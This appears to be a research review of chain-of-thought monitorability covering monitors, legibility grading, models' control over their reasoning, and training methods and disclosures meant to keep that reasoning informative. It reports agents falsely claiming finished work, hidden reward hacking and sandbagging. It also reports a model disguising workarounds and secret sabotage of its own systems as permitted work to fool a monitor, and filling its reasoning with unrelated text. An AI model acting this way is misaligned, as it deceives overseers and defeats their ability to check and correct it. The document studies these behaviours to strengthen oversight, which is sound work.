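Two 2026 papers give more direct evidence on false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete work were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. *AgentSWE*, which tests coding agents on building other agents, compared final reports with the record of each run. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted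 none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These were ordinary final reports, with no reward for honesty. They support the idea that an admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success.

Confessions might be easier to verify if the judge could also see a journal like the one in Bobadilla and colleagues' harness. An agent could not credibly deny changing a test file or claim to have run a check that never ran. The journal would help much less with sandbagging, where the only visible action may be a wrong answer and the question is why the model gave it.

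## Monitoring research: required form and readable reasoning

An observer usually has to read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave a wrong answer. Developers automate this with a monitor, typically a second language model that reads an agent's reasoning, its actions or both, and flags misbehaviour. Actions are often enough to reveal obvious harm, such as deleting a database, but not sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors given the chain of thought outperformed those given only actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

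A monitor can work from an incomplete account of a model's computation. Suppose a coding agent writes, "The test wants 7 rejected, so I'll return false for 7." A monitor can predict the cheat from this sentence, even though it omits how the agent noticed the conflict and what else it considered. A longer, accurate account of how the agent read the test file would be useless to the monitor without that sentence.

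Ordinary training does little to preserve information in the chain of thought that only a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a rewarded output, while a monitor uses the same text to predict properties of that output. The information can therefore disappear, for example when developers train a model to reason more briefly. Required annotation is an attempt to restore it by asking the model for it.

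### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues use a grading model to score legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. For legibility, 0 means gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, and 4 means that the user can easily follow all of it. (The language rule gives developers a reason to prescribe the language of the thinking, even though doing so reduces accuracy.) For coverage, 0 means that the text contains none of the necessary steps, and 4 means that it contains all of them.

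Neat tags can raise the first score without affecting the second. Here are two possible traces for 23 × 17:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: multiply the two numbers. Calculation: I work out the product carefully. Check: the result is consistent. Confidence: 95. Answer: 391. | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| 230 and 161, so 391. | 3 or 4 | 4 |

The scores are estimates based on the rubric, not measurements. Every sentence of the tagged trace is clear, but neither product appears in it, so a reader would have to redo the multiplication. Real models do write like this. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, put placeholders in its XML replies.

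Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to problems hard enough that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve them, because on easy problems the written reasoning may be just for show. Many of the tasks for which developers require labels are routine, so a high coverage score would mean less on those tasks.

Emmons and colleagues checked the grader by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility scores to half the maximum or less. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage scores but often left legibility high, as in the tagged example. Undamaged reasoning from five 2025 models scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage.

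A false report can get full marks on both scales. Coverage does not drop when part of the text contradicts the final answer. On multiple-choice questions, an answer reported as a random guess gets full coverage, because a guess has no steps to leave out. Emmons and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by reasoning badly and then reporting that it guessed. A required label that included "guess" as an option would make this easier.

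### Whether a model can follow instructions about its thinking

The thinking stage is often the most useful text for a monitor, so a developer might want the tags there. CoT-Control, a test suite by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, measures whether a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* summarises the results from March 2026. The suite has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as to think only in lowercase letters, to avoid certain keywords, or to add a given word to every sentence. Adding a given word closely resembles adding a required label, except that the word carries no information.

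The 13 reasoning models in the study followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They had usually understood it, and many noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply but still didn't correct themselves. Models follow instructions about their visible output far more easily. When Tam and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several years older, for JSON, almost all of its output was valid. The gap is very wide, although the two tasks are too different for a matched comparison.

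Control also varied with the model and the length of its reasoning. In two families of open-weight models, larger models did somewhat better, though the gains shrank at the largest sizes. Models that reasoned for longer did worse. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. Automatically optimised prompts raised it on the instructions used to optimise them, but much less on new kinds of instruction.

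A developer who asked one of these models for a confidence tag after every step of its thinking would therefore have received few tags. Hard problems generally take more thinking, so the tags would most often have been missing on the problems where a monitor most needed them. Missing tags also complicate experiments, which then test the effect of requesting tags more than the effect of writing them, as happened with the intent statements.

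OpenAI welcomes the low scores because a model that can give its thinking any form on request could use the same ability to write innocent-looking thoughts for a monitor. A model that can't keep its thoughts in lowercase when asked probably can't rewrite them to hide a plan either. Control over letter case is only indirect evidence about deception, and OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals of their own accord. Reasoning that a model can't control may also be uninformative, since the model may leave out the important part without trying to.

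### The newer models

These results were out of date within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives new CoT-Control scores for three models. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so the fairest comparison uses chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Scores rose on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction.

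Reinforcement learning had made the OLMo model worse at controlling its thinking, but Astra got better at it during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the increase. As Astra's control increased, so did its ability to solve tasks without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control. The result for OLMo, a small model trained only on mathematics, evidently does not generalize.

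Two examples in the system card show that how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning depends on the kind of instruction the model is given. In one, Astra had to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout its thinking while it solved a physics problem. The text is ugly, but it includes the equations and intermediate values, so a monitor loses little information. In the other, OpenAI told Astra not to think about the question. Astra gave the right answer, but its thinking described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and dust floating in the air, so a monitor could learn nothing from it.

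That question was only about which official had a certain nickname, which a model can recall without working anything out. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text. But Astra needs written reasoning for far fewer tasks than earlier models did, so this finding applies to less of its behaviour.

This change makes a required tag much more likely to appear in the thinking stage, but it also makes the tag weaker evidence of how the model reasoned. A model that can fill its thinking with scenery can also fill it with tags, and solve the problem without using either.

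OpenAI also tested directly how much a monitor could learn about Astra. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score is essentially the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. With only the chain of thought to read, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths, but it scored higher on Astra when it could see only actions and final outputs.

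Most of the loss came from thinking that was short or empty, and the gap narrowed when the chains of thought were long. A required reasoning field might help in the short or empty cases. In other cases, the reasoning was present but misled the monitor. On a set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, yet its reasoning presented what looked like an independent medical argument. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as a way around the constraint. Astra would probably write the same euphemism in a required reasoning field.

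An agent can mislead even a monitor that sees everything by giving a misleading reason for its actions. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage a simulated copy of its own systems. Astra sent requests to an unmonitored server and described this as a narrow, permitted test within its real work, and the monitor did not raise a sufficient alarm. A harness that requires an agent to declare its intent has the same weakness, because the agent chooses the wording.

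Simply telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. A developer who explains in the prompt that the tags are for a monitor might get less reasoning to monitor. However, most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. OpenAI also found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions.

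Other developers report smaller changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its thinking than Claude Mythos Preview with the best prompt. Google DeepMind found no more control in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal lengths. That may not be very reassuring, because *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro already controlled its thinking better than any other current model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a wider trend in pre-release tests, with several of the properties that make models monitorable weakening.

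### Training the reasoning to be informative

Direct training pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative. In a small Google DeepMind training run that Cheng quotes, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn reward without doing the task) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anwar and colleagues try to avoid this by rewarding the text only for how much it reveals about the model's own output. Their method uses no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor that the model could learn to fool.

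For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ … zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the chain zᵢ with output oᵢ is

r = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (1/n) Σ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output and the sum runs over all n chains. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after any of them. Suppose a model answers a question four times and one of the answers is the single token B. If B has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log (0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If B has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because someone who knew the question would learn nothing more about the answer from reading the chain.

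Training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the chains, so the model gains nothing by improving chains that are already clear. A penalty also keeps the model from changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Without it, the model could earn the reward with a private code, such as starting every unsafe answer with the same innocent phrase.

One remaining weakness is that the formula would reward a chain of thought that just announced "I will answer B" as much as a full explanation. The experiments therefore have to test whether the method improves the content of the reasoning.

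In their first experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 120B to think more briefly, which lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then used further training to try to repair the reasoning. This recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, which were not part of the training, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

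The next model, Qwen2.5 7B, had learned to cheat on programming tests and to hide this from a monitor. Training changed both its reports and its behaviour:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

These figures imply that undetected cheating fell from about 85 solutions in 100 to about 17. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, since only about 26 would have gone undetected even at the old detection rate. Anwar and colleagues call this "replacement", in which the model reasons differently and reaches a different result, as opposed to "revelation", in which it does the same thing but writes it down. When they had one version of the model write code from the other's chains of thought, most of the improvement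 came from the new chains. The old model wrote correct code when given them.

A third model, trained to deny product defects to customers, showed a similar mixture. It denied the defect in 24.5% of the cases that had one, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%.

The better test of informativeness starts with an undamaged model. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on each of three sets of harmful requests. Two monitors then predicted from part of the chain of thought whether the rest of the reply would be safe, and a probe made the same prediction from the model's activations. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each monitor and the probe, which is the average of the percentage of safe replies and the percentage of unsafe replies it identified correctly. Guessing scores 50%.

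| Requests | Unsafe replies | GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen3.5 35B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The SORRY-Bench row is the most useful because prediction improved by about 5 points there even though the share of unsafe replies hardly changed. The reasoning had therefore become more informative as well as more orderly. The monitors still missed a great deal, and the probe outperformed both on every set, so the activations held information that the monitors could not get from the text.

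The evidence that the model relies more on its written reasoning is weaker. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer by 10 percentage points or more. For the undamaged GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA-Diamond, this share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error, while the average chain grew from 71 sentences to 115. The extra sentences may help a monitor but have little effect on the answer, which would make some of them performed reasoning.

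The training did not clearly reduce accuracy. After the shortened reasoning was repaired, task performance on MMLU-Pro and AIME held steady or improved. The main drawback was the effect on length. The method also did not noticeably increase the model's control over its thinking. A model that learned to shape its text at will could later use that skill against a monitor. In a post about the same work, also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the training made reasoning and output more consistent with each other in every setting. The model both described its behaviour better and behaved more as it described.

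None of these models had to label its work. The same reward could in principle apply to a required label. A label would then be rewarded only if it made the model's next action easier to predict, so tagging every answer 95 would bring no reward.

### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can rarely check any of this because developers usually keep raw chains of thought private. Davies and Bearman propose that developers of the most advanced models regularly publish five indicators, one for each condition that monitoring depends on.

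| Condition | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| The model still needs written reasoning | Access to raw chains of thought and details of the architecture for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | Average legibility on the scale from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the computation | Results of several faithfulness tests, before and after training |
| The monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor |
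| Reading the reasoning helps | Results for monitors that see actions, reasoning or both |

They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored for how informative, verifiable and practical each would be. They ask for several faithfulness tests because each detects a different problem. Changing a hint in the prompt can expose reasons that the model leaves out, deleting steps can show whether the model needs them, and rewording the text can reveal a hidden code. They also recommend publishing scores for control of the chain of thought to supplement the five.

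Davies and Bearman's review of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which covers the period up to mid-October 2026, found that no company had published all five indicators, though each indicator had been published by at least one company. The companies use different tests and settings, so their figures are not directly comparable. Raw reasoning is the hardest item to obtain, because competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to groups such as accredited researchers, governments and evaluators who work inside the companies.

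The list includes legibility but not coverage, so the tagged trace for 23 × 17 would get the top score for legibility. The last indicator better shows whether required labels are worth having. A developer could run a monitor on the same records with and without the labels, and publish the difference in how much misbehaviour it detects.

Publication may not be enough to stop the decline. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, which drew considerable scrutiny, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation alone may not preserve readable reasoning.
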